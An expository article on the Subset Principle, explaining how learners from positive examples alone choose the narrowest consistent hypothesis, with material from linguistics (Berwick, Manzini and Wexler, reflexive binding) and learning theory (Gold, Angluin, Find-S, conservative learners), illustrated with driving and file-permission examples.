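# The Subset Principle: choosing the narrowest hypothesis when every example is positive

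## The problem of learning from permitted examples alone

Under the Subset Principle, a learner who sees only examples of what is correct or allowed should never adopt a hypothesis when a strictly narrower one also fits all of those examples. Linguists developed the principle around 1980 to explain how children could learn a grammar when hardly anyone tells them which sentences are wrong. An artificial agent faces the same difficulty when it has to work out what it may do from records of people behaving acceptably.

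English speakers say both "I gave the hat to her" and "I gave her the hat". With "donate", they accept "I donated a hat to the shop" but not "I donated the shop a hat". *Sampling Assumptions Affect Use of Indirect Negative Evidence in Language Learning* uses this pair of verbs to point out that children hear mostly grammatical sentences and get little feedback about ungrammatical ones. A child who extends both patterns to "donate" may therefore never be corrected. She could avoid the mistake by repeating only what she has heard, but she would then miss correct sentences that she hasn't heard. In an example from *Preemption versus Entrenchment*, a child who knows "the ball rolled" and "the man rolled the ball" hears "the vase broke". She can then correctly say "Daddy broke the vase", a sentence she has never heard.

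Suppose an engineer gives a driving system only a few thousand recordings of safe trips along one road. The car never exceeds 50 kilometres an hour in any of them, although any speed up to 60 would be safe there. The system might conclude that the limit is 50, that it is 60, or that speed doesn't matter on this road. All three conclusions fit every recording. *Learning a concept using only positive examples* describes the general worry in machine learning: training data seem to mark out a domain in which people judge confidently, and a learned concept can differ from human judgment on edge cases outside it.

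### Which mistakes the examples can expose

A positive example is one that the learner knows belongs to the thing it is trying to learn, such as a grammatical sentence or a permitted act. A negative example is one that the learner knows does not belong, such as a sentence that a parent corrects or a manoeuvre that somebody has marked as forbidden. A hypothesis is a candidate answer, treated as the set of everything it allows, and the hypothesis class is all the hypotheses the learner can consider. A hypothesis is consistent if it allows every positive example seen so far. It overgeneralizes if it allows something that the target (the right answer) does not, and it undergeneralizes if it refuses something the target allows.

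Because hypotheses are sets here, "narrower" has an exact meaning. One hypothesis is strictly narrower than another if the second allows everything the first does and something more. How strict or how short the underlying rule looks is a separate matter. Lust (1986), in *Remarks on the Psychological Reality of the Subset Principle*, gives a toy case: one language contains the strings "bbbbbb" and "ababab", another only "ababab". The second is narrower, yet the same highly restrictive type of grammar can generate either. (Lust thought that for children the restrictiveness of the grammar was the better measure, which is a different principle under the same name.)

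Suppose the driving system has settled on 50 as its speed limit. The first safe recording of a car doing 55 contradicts that hypothesis, so the system has to widen it. If the system has instead settled on "any speed", every safe recording fits, whether the car is doing 40, 55 or 60. Only a recording labeled "unsafe", such as one of a car doing 90, would expose the mistake, and the system gets no such recordings.

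The same argument applies outside driving. If a hypothesis contains the whole target and more, every positive example also lies inside the hypothesis, so no number of positive examples can contradict it. A learner could still become suspicious because nobody in the recordings ever drives at 90, but to count that absence as evidence, it needs some assumption about how the examples reached it.

A child who says "goed" illustrates the problem on a small scale. Berwick (2003) distinguishes two situations in the lecture slides *Language Acquisition Part 1*. With negative examples, an adult's reaction tells the child that "went" is good and "goed" is bad. With positive examples alone, nobody reacts to "goed", and at some point the child hears an adult say "went". That is evidence for "went" but not against "goed", since a language can have two past tenses for one verb, as English does with "dreamed"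 and "dreamt".

Many wrong hypotheses are too narrow in some cases and too broad in others. Say the learner believes that it may drive at up to 50 by day and at any speed at night, but the true limit is 60 at all times. A daytime recording at 55 contradicts only the part of the hypothesis that was too narrow. The learner can correct the daytime limit and still believe that any speed is allowed at night.

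Positive examples expose an overly narrow hypothesis only if the cases it wrongly excludes eventually appear. Mathematical treatments usually guarantee this by assuming that the learner receives an endless stream in which every sentence of the language occurs at least once. A finite set of recordings offers no such guarantee. If no recorded driver ever exceeds 50, a system that has inferred a limit of 50 will never revise it. More positive examples can therefore correct a hypothesis that is too narrow, but they cannot by themselves correct one that is too broad.

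That argument for caution depends only on which mistakes a learner can correct later. It applies even when the mistake is harmless, as with "I donated the shop a hat." For the driving system, there is also a separate reason for caution, because the uncorrected mistake may kill someone.

### How narrow is narrow enough

Narrowness comes in degrees, and a puzzle with numbers shows this well. It comes from Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, an article on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Somebody has a set of numbers in mind, and the learner finds out that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to it. In the original the learner also hears that 4, 14 and 28 do not belong, which is enough to rule out "all whole numbers". Take those three negative examples away and that hypothesis comes back in, at the wide end of a ladder:

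| Hypothesis | Numbers it allows | A later positive example that would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 | 7 |
| Primes from 3 to 19 | 7 | 9 |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 | 21 |
| All odd numbers | infinitely many | 4 |
| All whole numbers | infinitely many | none |

Suppose the target is the primes from 3 to 19, and a learner has seen 3, 5, 13 and 19, so only 7, 11 and 17 are still to come. The primes include the four numbers already seen, and the odd numbers from 3 to 19 include all of these primes. A learner who starts by allowing only the four numbers has to give up that hypothesis when 7 arrives, and the next narrowest one, the primes, is correct. If the learner starts with the odd numbers instead, 7, 11 and 17 all fit, so the learner goes on allowing 9 and 15 forever.

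If these five hypotheses are the whole class, the Subset Principle chooses the bare list. That choice can't overgeneralize, but it is useless because it excludes every number the learner hasn't seen. If the list is removed from the class, the same four numbers lead the principle to choose the primes and predict 7, 11 and 17. Arbital's proposal rules out the list by requiring a concept that is simple as well as narrow.

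Berwick's slides make the point with an even simpler example. If only three sentences are possible, there are eight possible languages, counting the empty one. A learner who considers all eight and hears the first sentence learns nothing about the other two, and must hear every sentence in the language before it knows the language. A second learner considers only two languages, one containing the first and second sentences and the other containing only the third. When this learner hears the first sentence, it knows that the second is also in the language. It can extrapolate only because it cannot consider the other six languages. The Subset Principle adds no extrapolation and only selects among the hypotheses that fit the examples, so how well a learner generalizes with it depends mostly on which hypotheses the learner can consider.

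Hypotheses also don't usually fall into a single order, as the numbers do. Pinker (1979), in *Formal models of language learning*, lists six languages that could have produced the single sentence "the dog barks". They include all sequences of article, noun and verb, that one sentence alone, and that sentence together with everything in the *New York Times* of July 4, 1976. The one-sentence language is contained in all the others, so the rule picks it. If that language is removed from the class, the article-noun-verb language and the newspaper language remain, and neither contains the other. Each is then a most specific generalization, meaning a consistent hypothesis with no narrower consistent hypothesis in the class, and the ban on needlessly wide hypotheses gives no reason to prefer one to the other. Establishing which classes always leave exactly one most specific generalization requires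 a proof.

### Where the rule came from

E. Mark Gold formalized the problem in 1967. In his model, a learner hears an endless stream of sentences from a language, one at a time, and guesses the language after each. It succeeds if, from some point on, its guesses are right and never change. Gold showed that no learner can succeed on every language in a class that contains all the finite languages and at least one infinite language. To learn the infinite language, the learner must at some point guess it after hearing only a finite number of sentences. But those sentences also make up a finite language. If that is the target, the rest of the stream only repeats them, and the learner never gets evidence that its guess was too large.

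In Pinker's summary of the results, a learner given both positive and negative examples can in principle learn very large classes of language, including one that he assumes is wide enough to contain every human language. With positive examples only, the class of finite languages is the only one on his list that remains learnable.

Berwick's slides conclude from Gold's theorem that the child must start with a restricted set of possible grammars, and identify this restriction with Universal Grammar, the inborn knowledge of language that Noam Chomsky proposed. Johnson (2004) describes a longer argument often presented with the theorem, which holds that the lack of negative evidence proves children have an innate ability specific to language, and notes that views differ on what the theorem shows. The first conclusion is much better supported than the second. The theorem implies that something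 must restrict the hypotheses or enrich the evidence, but not that it must be specific to language, and Berwick's slides leave open whether the learning method is general.

In 1979, C. L. Baker applied the problem to particular verbs. He asked how a person's early experience of a language determines that person's adult intuitions about it, a question now known as the projection problem (quoted in the 2014 blog post *bakers paradox bigger than you think*). "Tell" and "promise" can be used in both of the sentence patterns that "give" allows, but "donate" can be used in only one. Yang (2015) describes the resulting paradox as the problem of finding the line between possible and impossible sentences when every example is a possible one. Either something keeps children from using "donate" in both patterns, or they make that error and unlearn it although nobody corrects them.

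Children do make some such errors. Berwick lists "unsqueeze" and "deliver the library the book" among the things they have to stop saying. He also cites Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon, who found in 1970 that parents correct the meaning of what children say but not the form. Correction may fail even when a parent persists. In an exchange that David McNeill recorded in 1966, a child says "Nobody don't like me" and the mother repeatedly supplies "Nobody likes me", until the child finally says "Nobody don't likes me".

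In 1980 Dana Angluin identified the condition a class of languages must meet to be learnable from positive examples alone. Roughly, each language must have a finite "telltale" set of its own sentences that no narrower language in the class fully contains. Once the learner has heard the telltale, it can guess that language without fear of overgeneralizing. Lust's paper presents this condition as the definition of the Subset Principle. The two are related, but Angluin's condition is a property of a hypothesis class, while the Subset Principle is a rule for choosing a hypothesis, which a learner can follow faithfully even in a class where it doesn't help.

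A year later François Dell found the same problem in French pronunciation. Speakers may pronounce *table* with or without its final *l*, but they can drop an *l* only when it ends the word and follows certain consonants, such as *b*. A rule allowing them to drop any *l* anywhere would be shorter, and linguists of the time expected learners to prefer the shorter rule. Yet nothing a French speaker says could refute that rule, because it makes dropping optional, so words that keep their *l* fit it too. A learner who prefers simple rules would therefore adopt the broad one and hear no example that corrects it. Dell proposed that the learner instead prefer, of two such grammars, the one that allows less.

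Robert Berwick made this preference the centre of a theory of learning, first in his MIT thesis, *Locality principles and the acquisition of syntactic knowledge* (Berwick 1982), and then in a 1985 book. In the thesis, as quoted by Lust, he calls the Subset Principle "a necessary condition for acquisition from positive-only evidence". He also made the ambitious claim that it accounted for all the separate constraints linguists had proposed on the order in which children acquire language. If he was right, a single rule would predict which grammar a child tries first.

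Later writers usually credit the rule to the book. Biberauer and Roberts, in *The Return of the Subset Principle*, give it in a wording from 1993, on which the learner must guess "the smallest possible language compatible with the input" at each stage. Berwick's version was a prohibition: the learner may not guess a language if some other possible language fits the evidence and is a proper subset of that guess. The positive wording is closer to that of Rita Manzini and Kenneth Wexler, who in 1987 restated the rule for parameters, points on which grammars differ and which have a fixed set of possible values. Their learner picks the value whose language is compatible with the data and is the smallest of the compatible ones. (Both versions take it for granted that the learner still has the earlier data to check against, and a learner without memory does not.)

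Forbidding the superset and requiring the smallest set lead to the same choice on the ladder of numbers, but they can differ when hypotheses overlap and neither contains the other. Suppose the learner hears the first of the three possible sentences and is considering two languages, one that adds the second sentence and one that adds the third. Berwick's prohibition allows either language, but Manzini and Wexler's requirement can't be met because there is no smallest set. Manzini and Wexler could still require one because they assumed that the values of a parameter always yield languages nested one inside the next.

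## Proofs about the narrowest hypothesis

The nesting that Manzini and Wexler assumed guarantees a smallest hypothesis, but a weaker condition is enough. A class is closed under intersection if, for any collection of its hypotheses, the hypothesis that allows only what they all allow is also in the class. In such a class, any examples that fit some hypothesis have exactly one most specific generalization. If the target is in the class, that generalization never allows anything the target forbids.

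### Why the common part is safe

Suppose the learner has seen some positive examples and at least one hypothesis fits them. Take every consistent hypothesis and form their intersection, the set of things that all of them allow. Each of these hypotheses allows all the examples, so the intersection does too. Because the class is closed under intersection, the intersection is itself a consistent hypothesis. It also lies inside every other consistent hypothesis, since it contains only what they have in common. With S for the set of examples and H for the class, the narrowest hypothesis is

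N(S) = ⋂ { h ∈ H : S ⊆ h }.

Now assume that the target is in the class. It allows all the examples, so it is one of the hypotheses intersected to form N(S), and it therefore allows everything that N(S) allows. The learner can only err by refusing something the target allows. This holds for any number of examples, whoever chose them. New examples can only remove hypotheses from the intersection, so N(S) never shrinks, and the learner never has to forbid something it previously allowed.

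Suppose a driving system describes each moment by its speed and its distance from the car ahead. Each hypothesis is a box with a lowest and highest speed and a smallest and largest gap. Where boxes overlap, the common part is also a box. Three safe demonstrations show 30 km/h with a gap of 20 metres, 50 km/h with 40 metres, and 45 km/h with 25 metres. The narrowest box containing all three runs from 30 to 50 km/h and from 20 to 40 metres. It allows 40 km/h at 30 metres, which nobody demonstrated. If the true rule is a larger box that contains this one, such as up to 60 km/h with a gap of 15 to 100 metres, everything in the small box is safe.

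But suppose the true rule is that the gap in metres must be at least half the speed in km/h. All three demonstrations obey it. The box, however, allows 50 km/h with a gap of 20 metres, where the rule requires 25. About a sixteenth of the box breaks the rule. The proof is still valid, but it doesn't apply here because the true rule has a slanted edge and so is not a box.

More demonstrations make this worse. A safe recording of 20 km/h at 10 metres expands the box to 20–50 km/h and 10–40 metres, so it allows 50 km/h at 10 metres. Safe recordings also can't show that boxes are the wrong shape, because a larger box will always fit them.

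This error can be fixed by using a different class, in which each hypothesis requires a gap of at least a fixed multiple of the speed. A higher multiple gives a narrower hypothesis, and the highest that still fits the three original demonstrations is 25/45, or about 0.56. At 50 km/h the system would then keep at least 28 metres away, a little more than it needs to. It would also accept 150 km/h at 84 metres, which is right only if no speed limit applies. The guarantee always depends on whether the target is in the class, and positive examples alone may never show whether it is.

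The class of all finite sets is also closed under intersection, so the proof covers it. For this class, the narrowest hypothesis is the list of examples seen so far. Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles (2007), in *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data*, give this as one of the simplest cases of successful learning. If the target is finite, the list is eventually complete and stops changing. The learner then succeeds by Gold's standard, although it never allows anything it hasn't already seen.

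### When there are several narrowest hypotheses, or none

Let each hypothesis consist of at most two intervals of whole numbers, and let the examples be 1, 5 and 10. One interval must then contain at least two of the examples and every number between them. The learner can choose {1 to 5, 10} or {1, 5 to 10}. Both are most specific generalizations, and neither contains the other.

If the target is {1, 5 to 10} and the learner chooses {1 to 5, 10}, it wrongly allows 2, 3 and 4, even though it obeys the Subset Principle and the target is in the class. It will recover if all the target's numbers eventually appear. Seeing 7 rules out its guess, and once it has seen every number from 5 to 10, the target is the only narrowest hypothesis left. Until then, it may allow numbers outside the target.

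A cautious learner could still take the intersection and accept a hypothesis from outside the class. This is safe by the same argument as before, but here the learner never generalizes. For any unseen number between two examples, some pair of intervals covers everything except the gap around that number. No unseen number belongs to all the consistent hypotheses, so the intersection always contains only the examples.

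Intersections work much better in some other classes. Lange and colleagues describe languages built from patterns in which a part may repeat one or more times. For example, "ab", "abb" and "abbb" all fit the pattern "a, then one or more b's". Each string belongs to only finitely many of these languages, so a learner can list all the languages that contain the first string it hears. It then crosses out each language that lacks a later string and guesses the intersection of the rest. The target is never crossed out, and eventually every language still on the list contains the whole target, so their intersection is the target. The learner doesn't have to store the strings, because it needs only the list of remaining languages.

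A class can also lack a narrowest consistent hypothesis. Suppose each hypothesis allows all speeds strictly below some limit, where the limit can be any real number, and the learner sees a safe car doing 50. Any limit above 50 fits, such as 51, 50.1 or 50.01, so there is no lowest one. Taken literally, the Subset Principle rules out every hypothesis here. The intersection of any two hypotheses is in the class, because it is the one with the lower limit, but the intersection of all the consistent ones is "50 or less", which is not in the class. The proof therefore needs the class to be closed under intersections of infinite collections as well as pairs.

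### Computing the narrowest hypothesis

Listing every consistent hypothesis is rarely practical and often unnecessary. Tom Mitchell's textbook chapter *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering* describes Find-S, an algorithm that starts with the narrowest hypothesis in the class and widens it only as far as each positive example requires.

The chapter's example is learning on which days Aldo enjoys his favourite water sport. Six attributes describe each day: sky, air temperature, humidity, wind, water temperature and forecast. A hypothesis gives each attribute either a required value or a "?", meaning any value will do. There are 96 possible days and 973 distinct hypotheses. Find-S begins with the hypothesis that Aldo never enjoys the sport.

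| Day Aldo enjoyed | Hypothesis after that day |
|---|---|
| Sunny, warm, normal humidity, strong wind, warm water, unchanged forecast | Exactly that kind of day |
| The same, but with high humidity | Sunny, warm, ?, strong wind, warm water, unchanged forecast |
| High humidity again, but with cool water and a changing forecast | Sunny, warm, ?, strong wind, ?, ? |

After three examples the hypothesis covers eight kinds of day, five of which the learner has never seen.

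The original data also include a rainy, cold day that Aldo did not enjoy, which Find-S ignores. The chapter justifies this with the argument from the proof above: the narrowest hypothesis lies inside the target, so no correctly labeled negative example can fall inside it. If a negative example did fall inside it, either the target is not in the class or somebody mislabeled an example. In the driving case, a recording of 50 km/h at 20 metres marked "unsafe" would show that boxes are the wrong class, but only to a learner that uses negative examples.

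Errors among the positive examples do more damage. If a dangerous recording of 50 km/h at 5 metres is included among the safe ones, the bottom of the box drops to 5 metres. Later recordings can't undo this because they can only widen the box. The Subset Principle doesn't prevent the error, because it requires the learner to fit every example.

Find-S returns one hypothesis and doesn't show how many others would fit. The set of all hypotheses consistent with the examples is called the version space, and Mitchell's candidate-elimination algorithm keeps track of it by storing only its most specific and most general members. After Aldo's three good days, the version space has eight hypotheses, since each of the three remaining requirements (sunny, warm, strong wind) may be real or a coincidence. The bad day eliminates the hypothesis with no requirements and the one that requires only strong wind,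 but it doesn't change the most specific hypothesis.

Without the bad day, the general boundary would stay at "every day", however many good days the learner saw. A learner with only positive examples can therefore prove that some unseen days are good, provided its assumptions hold. It can never prove that any day is bad, so a day outside the narrowest hypothesis may still be good.

*A Version Space Approach to Learning Context-free Grammars* (VanLehn and Ball, 1987) points out that when the language for stating hypotheses is powerful enough, no algorithm can carry out some of the updates needed to keep track of the possible hypotheses.

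Gordon Plotkin gave a method in 1970 for hypotheses with more structure than a row of attributes. His "least general generalization" of two expressions is the narrowest pattern that matches both. The method compares the expressions part by part, keeps whatever they share, and puts a variable where they differ. If the same pair of differing parts turns up again, it uses the same variable again. Suppose an administrator's records show two permitted file copies:

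| | Copy from | Copy to |
|---|---|---|
| First permitted copy | /home/ana/report | /backup/ana/report |
| Second permitted copy | /home/ben/notes | /backup/ben/notes |
| Least general generalization | /home/X/Y | /backup/X/Y |

In two places, one example has "ana" where the other has "ben", so X appears twice. The pattern allows copying any user's file to that user's own backup folder under the same name, but not copying Ana's report into Ben's folder. Find-S, with a separate attribute for each part of the path, would have put an independent "?" in all four places and allowed that copy. Each method picks the narrowest hypothesis available to it, and Plotkin's is narrower because his class contains patterns with repeated variables.

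A third permitted copy, from /home/ana/report to /backup/ana/report-old, would loosen the pattern to "/home/X/Y to /backup/X/Z". Any user's file could then overwrite any file in the same user's backup folder. Because X stands for every user, patterns of this kind can't exclude a user whose files nobody may copy. If the real policy has such an exception, the guarantee fails as it did for the boxes.

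### Is the rule necessary?

Berwick called the Subset Principle necessary for learning from positive examples. If he meant that every successful learner obeys it at every step, a contrived learner is enough to refute him. On the ladder of numbers, suppose a learner guesses "all whole numbers" for its first hundred examples, whatever they are, and follows the Subset Principle from then on. It breaks the rule at first and still ends up with the right answer, although it does so by abandoning a guess that no example had contradicted.

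Learning theorists call a learner conservative if it changes its hypothesis only when an example contradicts it. Berwick was right about conservative learners. Positive examples never contradict a strict superset of the target, so a conservative learner that guesses one can never abandon it. To learn every language in a class, it must therefore never guess a strict superset of the target. In practice this means obeying the Subset Principle, because any narrower language in the class that also fits the examples could be the target.

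Some classes that a computer program can learn from positive examples cannot be learned by any program that obeys the rule, so a more serious version of the necessity claim is false for learners that are computer programs. Lange and colleagues present an example that Lange and Zeugmann had constructed earlier.

Each string in the class's languages is a row of a's followed by a row of b's, and the number of a's, k, identifies a computer program. For every k, the class contains the infinite language "k a's, then any number of b's". If program k halts after s steps when run on its own number, the class also contains the finite languages "k a's, then at most one b", "k a's, then at most two b's" and so on up to "k a's, then at most s b's".

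A learner that is allowed to retreat to a narrower guess can learn this class. It counts the a's in the first string to find k, guesses the infinite language, and runs program k a little further each time an example arrives. If the program never halts, the guess was right. If it halts, the learner knows s and therefore every language the target could be, so it can switch to the narrowest one that fits the examples.

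A conservative learner can't learn this class. Suppose it sees k a's followed by no b's, then k a's followed by one b, then two, and so on. The infinite language might be the target, so at some point the learner must guess a language that contains every string shown so far and the next one as well. Suppose it first does this after the string with m b's, where m is at least 1. If program k were going to halt after m or more steps, the language "at most m b's" would be in the class. That language would fit all the examples and be strictly narrower than the guess, which a conservative learner can't allow. So program k halts in fewer than m steps or not at all, and running it for m steps shows which. This procedure would work for every program and so would solve the halting problem, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can.

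Lange and colleagues conclude that overgeneralized guesses are in general inevitable in learning from positive examples, because of limits on what a learner can compute. A learner that knew which programs halt could always follow the Subset Principle without losing any learning power. The survey makes this precise with Angluin's telltales, the finite sets of examples that make a guess safe. A learner that may retreat from an overgeneralized guess needs only a procedure that lists each telltale's members, even if it never signals that the list is complete, whereas a conservative learner needs a procedure that finishes the list and stops.

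Kötzing and Palenta (2014), in *A Map of Update Constraints in Inductive Inference*, show that learners forbidden to guess a strict superset of the target can learn exactly the same classes as conservative learners. (*Normal Forms for (Semantically) Witness-Based Learners in Inductive Inference* (2020) calls learners under this kind of ban "target-cautious".) Learners forbidden only to retreat from a guess to a finite part of it lose just as much learning power, while those forbidden only to retreat to an infinite part lose none. The extra power of unrestricted learners thus comes entirely from being able to guess something broad and fall back to a finite set, as the learner in the halting example does.

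That learner also depends on time passing. If the target is "at most three b's", only four strings will ever appear, and the learner may have to change its guess long after seeing all four, when the program finally halts. A learner whose guess depends only on which examples it has seen, and not on how often or for how long, can't make that change. Kötzing and Palenta note the surprising earlier result that requiring such learners to be conservative doesn't reduce what they can learn.

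Zeugmann, Lange and Kapur (1992), in *Characterizations of Class Preserving Monotonic and Dual Monotonic Language Learning*, report that adding negative examples also lets conservative learners learn everything that other learners can, at least in classes where a program can check whether a string belongs to a given language. They find that with positive examples alone, requiring guesses only ever to grow, as N(S) does, limits what can be learned even more than conservatism does.

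Berwick's claim holds if "Subset Principle" means Angluin's condition, as Lust uses it. *The Synthesis of Language Learners* also uses the name for one of Angluin's conditions. A class must have telltales to be learnable, but that doesn't require a learner to choose the narrowest hypothesis at each step.

A linguist could fairly object that no child has to learn a language built around the halting problem. Lange and colleagues show that conservative learning is always possible when each example belongs to finitely many languages and a program can list them for any example. In the halting class, each string belongs to finitely many languages, but no program can list them for every string. Aldo's attributes and the file patterns meet both conditions. No algorithm can tell, for grammars in general, which languages lie inside which. But if human grammars form a small finite class and children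 can tell this for the languages in it, they could obey the Subset Principle and still learn every one of those languages, though other strategies could work too.

The results about conservative learners give weaker guarantees than they seem to for an agent that learns permissions. Learning theorists say that a learner overgeneralizes only when its guess contains the whole target and something more. If the target is {1, 5 to 10}, the guess {1 to 5, 10} doesn't count as overgeneralizing because it leaves out 6 to 9, even though it allows three forbidden numbers, 2, 3 and 4.

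A variant of the halting class makes the difference plain. Here, if program k halts after s steps, each narrower language allows up to some number of b's and also every number above s, with a gap in between. Lange and colleagues report that a conservative learner can learn this class, but only if it may use hypotheses that are not possible targets. Zeugmann and Lange, in *A Guided Tour Across the Boundaries of Learning Recursive Languages*, admit that it is tempting to exclude such hypotheses, since they can't be correct. (Kapur and Bilardi (1995), in *Language learning without overgeneralization*, consider a related restriction called prudence, under which a learner guesses only languages that it is able to learn.)

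One useful hypothesis of this kind is "k a's, then any number of b's such that program k is still running after that many steps". If the program never halts, this is the infinite language, which is correct. If the program halts after s steps, the hypothesis allows only fewer than s b's, so the first string with more than s b's contradicts it. The learner can then work out s and choose the narrowest language that fits. The learner never guesses a superset of the target. But until that string arrives, its guess may allow strings in the gap, and an agent acting on the guess could do forbidden things.

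## Evidence from the structure of grammars

The proofs start from a given class of hypotheses and mostly assume that the learner can tell which of them lie inside which. For human languages, linguists have to compare real grammars to find out which lie inside which. If those grammars run from narrow to wide, at least in parts, and a child has some way of knowing the order, then the child could use the Subset Principle. Only observing people can show whether anyone does. Pearl, in *How statistical learning can play well with Universal Grammar*, separates the space of grammars that a child can consider from the way the child moves through it. Comparing grammars gives evidence only about the space. As for how the child moves through it, Pearl suspects that simple counting can replace some of the built-in rules that linguists have proposed.

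### Whom "himself" can mean

In "John says that Tom admires himself", "himself" has to mean Tom. In the corresponding Japanese sentence, the reflexive *zibun* can also mean John. Manzini and Wexler built their main case on this difference in how far a reflexive may be from its antecedent, the word it refers back to.

A reflexive's governing category is the stretch of sentence in which it must find its antecedent. This is the smallest phrase or clause that contains both the reflexive and some further element, and Manzini and Wexler proposed that this element varies. Schulte-Nafeh and Dussias, in *Parameters, Learnability, and the Null Subject Parameter*, list the five values of the resulting "governing category parameter". Hirakawa (1990), in *A study of the L2 acquisition of English reflexives*, reports that Manzini and Wexler placed English at one end and Japanese and Korean at the other.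 Italian, Russian and Icelandic are the usual examples of the values in between. In the table, "self" stands for each language's reflexive, and in every sentence it means John.

| What the phrase or clause must have | Example | Reading that this value adds |
|---|---|---|
| A subject | English | John admires self |
| Inflection, which includes the "to" of an infinitive | Italian | John heard Tom's stories about self |
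| Tense | Russian | John wants Tom to admire self |
| Indicative tense | Icelandic | John demands that Tom admire self |
| The tense of the main clause | Japanese, Korean | John says that Tom admires self |

The phrase "Tom's stories about self" has a subject of its own, Tom. Under the first value the search for an antecedent stops there, so "self" can't mean John. The phrase has no inflection, however, so under the second value the search continues into the whole sentence and finds John. Each value allows the reading in its own row and all those above it. The five languages therefore allow one, two, three, four and five of these readings, each language inside the next. (A "language" here has to be a set of sentences paired with their meanings, since the words alone don't show whom "self" refers to. The child has to work that out from the situation.)

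A child who follows the Subset Principle starts with the first value, the narrowest. If she is learning English, she never has to change it. If she is learning Japanese, she moves to the last value, the widest, after one clear case of *zibun* in an ordinary "that" clause referring to someone outside the clause. A child learning English who started with the last value would never correct it, because every correct use of "himself" is consistent with it.

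The order is reversed for pronouns. A reflexive must have its antecedent inside the governing category and a pronoun must not, so a larger category allows more readings of "self" but fewer of "him". Under the first value, "him" can mean John in every sentence of the table except "John admires him", while under the last value it can't mean John in any of them. The child should therefore begin with the smallest category for reflexives and the largest for pronouns. Researchers have since tested this prediction on children and second-language learners.

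The parameter therefore has no narrow end as such, and the child must first know whether a new word is a reflexive or a pronoun. In his thesis, Berwick suggested that the Subset Principle could help here too. He argued that pronouns can appear in more structures than reflexives, so a child should at first assume that an unknown word is a reflexive. But as Lust points out, Berwick conceded that the two kinds of word appear in nearly complementary places. Neither set of structures contains the other, so the principle cannot determine which kind of word the child should assume first.

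The parameter also can't have a single setting for a whole language. In Icelandic, reflexives and pronouns have different governing categories. Reflexives within one language can also differ from each other, as Leonard Faltz had observed by 1977, according to Dominguez, Hicks and Song. Manzini and Wexler therefore attached the values to individual words.

### Do parameters produce nested languages?

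Manzini and Wexler added a second parameter, which determines whether a reflexive's antecedent must be a subject or can be anything. In "John told Tom about himself", "himself" can mean either man, but *zibun* could mean only John. Five values for the first parameter and two for the second give ten possible kinds of reflexive, which can no longer all be ordered from narrowest to widest. The English kind allows Tom as the antecedent in "John told Tom about self", which the Japanese kind forbids, while the Japanese kind allows John in "John says that Tom admires self", which the English kind forbids.

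Two requirements let a learner cope with this. The Subset Condition requires that, for any two values of a parameter, the language produced by one contain the language produced by the other. The Independence Principle requires that the settings of other parameters not change which language contains the other. Reflexives meet both requirements. A larger governing category adds readings whatever the antecedent rule, and allowing any antecedent adds readings whatever the category. A learner can thus move each parameter only as far as the examples require. The ten kinds are also closed under intersection. For example, the readings that the English and Japanese kinds both allow are exactly those allowed by a reflexive whose antecedent must be a nearby subject. So the learner always has a single narrowest hypothesis, even though some of the ten overlap.

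Berwick had treated inclusion between languages as something that may or may not occur. Manzini and Wexler made it a condition on what can be a parameter. They argued from learning theory that if the Subset Principle alone determines which value a child picks, the values of every parameter must produce nested languages. Schulte-Nafeh and Dussias find this needlessly restrictive, and it does assume nesting before the evidence has established it. The nesting found with reflexives supports the condition only if other parameters also produce nested languages.

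Many parameters don't produce languages where one contains the other. In some languages the object precedes the verb ("Joe Sue loves") and in others it follows ("Joe loves Sue"). Both kinds allow "Joe walks", but each also allows sentences that the other forbids. Biberauer and Roberts think most parameters are like this, and that the Subset Principle has arguably failed as a guide to setting them for that reason. In such cases the principle neither helps nor harms, since a child who guesses the wrong word order soon hears a sentence that contradicts the guess. *Language acquisition and the Subset Principle* (MacLaughlin 1995) examined several parameters that linguists had offered as examples of the principle, including the one for omitting subjects, and concluded that nobody had yet substantiated the principle's underlying assumption. MacLaughlin also rejected the governing category parameter.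 In her alternative, reflexives and similar words have three domains instead of five, and pronouns don't vary between languages. If she is right about pronouns, the reversed order doesn't matter for learning, because children have no setting to choose.

Whether one language is a subset of another can depend on how many facts a linguist puts into one parameter. Italian allows sentences with or without a subject pronoun, while English requires the pronoun, so on this fact alone the English type is a subset of the Italian type. But English also requires a meaningless "it" in "it is raining", where Italian has no subject. If the parameter includes this fact too, neither type is a subset of the other, because each allows sentences that the other doesn't.

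In 1986 Nina Hyams relied on this overlap. She proposed that all children start with the Italian setting, and that English-speaking children give it up when they notice expletives, the empty subjects "it" and "there". Schulte-Nafeh and Dussias point out that this works for every language only if two conditions hold. Languages that let speakers omit ordinary subjects must forbid expletives, since otherwise the Italian type would contain the English type. Languages that require ordinary subjects must also require expletives. German breaks the second condition, so a German child might never hear a sentence that corrects her.

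Smaller parameters nest more easily, but the child learns less from setting each one. Linguists had originally valued parameters because a child could learn many things about her language from one setting. If each word has its own value, she has to learn these things separately. Ken Safir objected in 1987 that Manzini and Wexler had avoided overgeneralization at the risk of undergeneralization. He noted that reflexives with distant antecedents take only subjects as antecedents, and two independent parameters can't express that regularity. Some parameters can't sensibly be set word by word. If objects follow verbs in a language, nobody expects a few verbs to follow their objects, and it would be odd for the child to check each verb.

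Biberauer and Roberts still apply the principle where a rule is optional. English speakers can say "Who did you talk to?" or "To whom did you talk?" A language could allow only the first pattern, only the second, or both, and the language that allows both contains the other two. They use such cases to explain changes in English. Until about 1400, a definite object could come before or after the verb. After that, only negative and quantified objects, such as "nothing", could still come before it. On their account, the evidence for the wider option had become ambiguous, so children settled on the narrower grammar.

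This is suggestive but weak evidence that children follow the Subset Principle. A child who has to fit every example would keep the wider option after hearing a single clear instance, so the explanation works only if children also disregard evidence that is too thin. And a child who has no preference for narrow grammars but drops whatever she rarely hears would have changed English in the same direction.

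### How could a learner know which language is narrower?

If some human languages are subsets of others, a child can follow the Subset Principle only if she can tell which ones. There seem to be three ways she could do this: by comparing the sets of sentences, by consulting an inborn list, or by using some property of the grammars that shows how wide they are.

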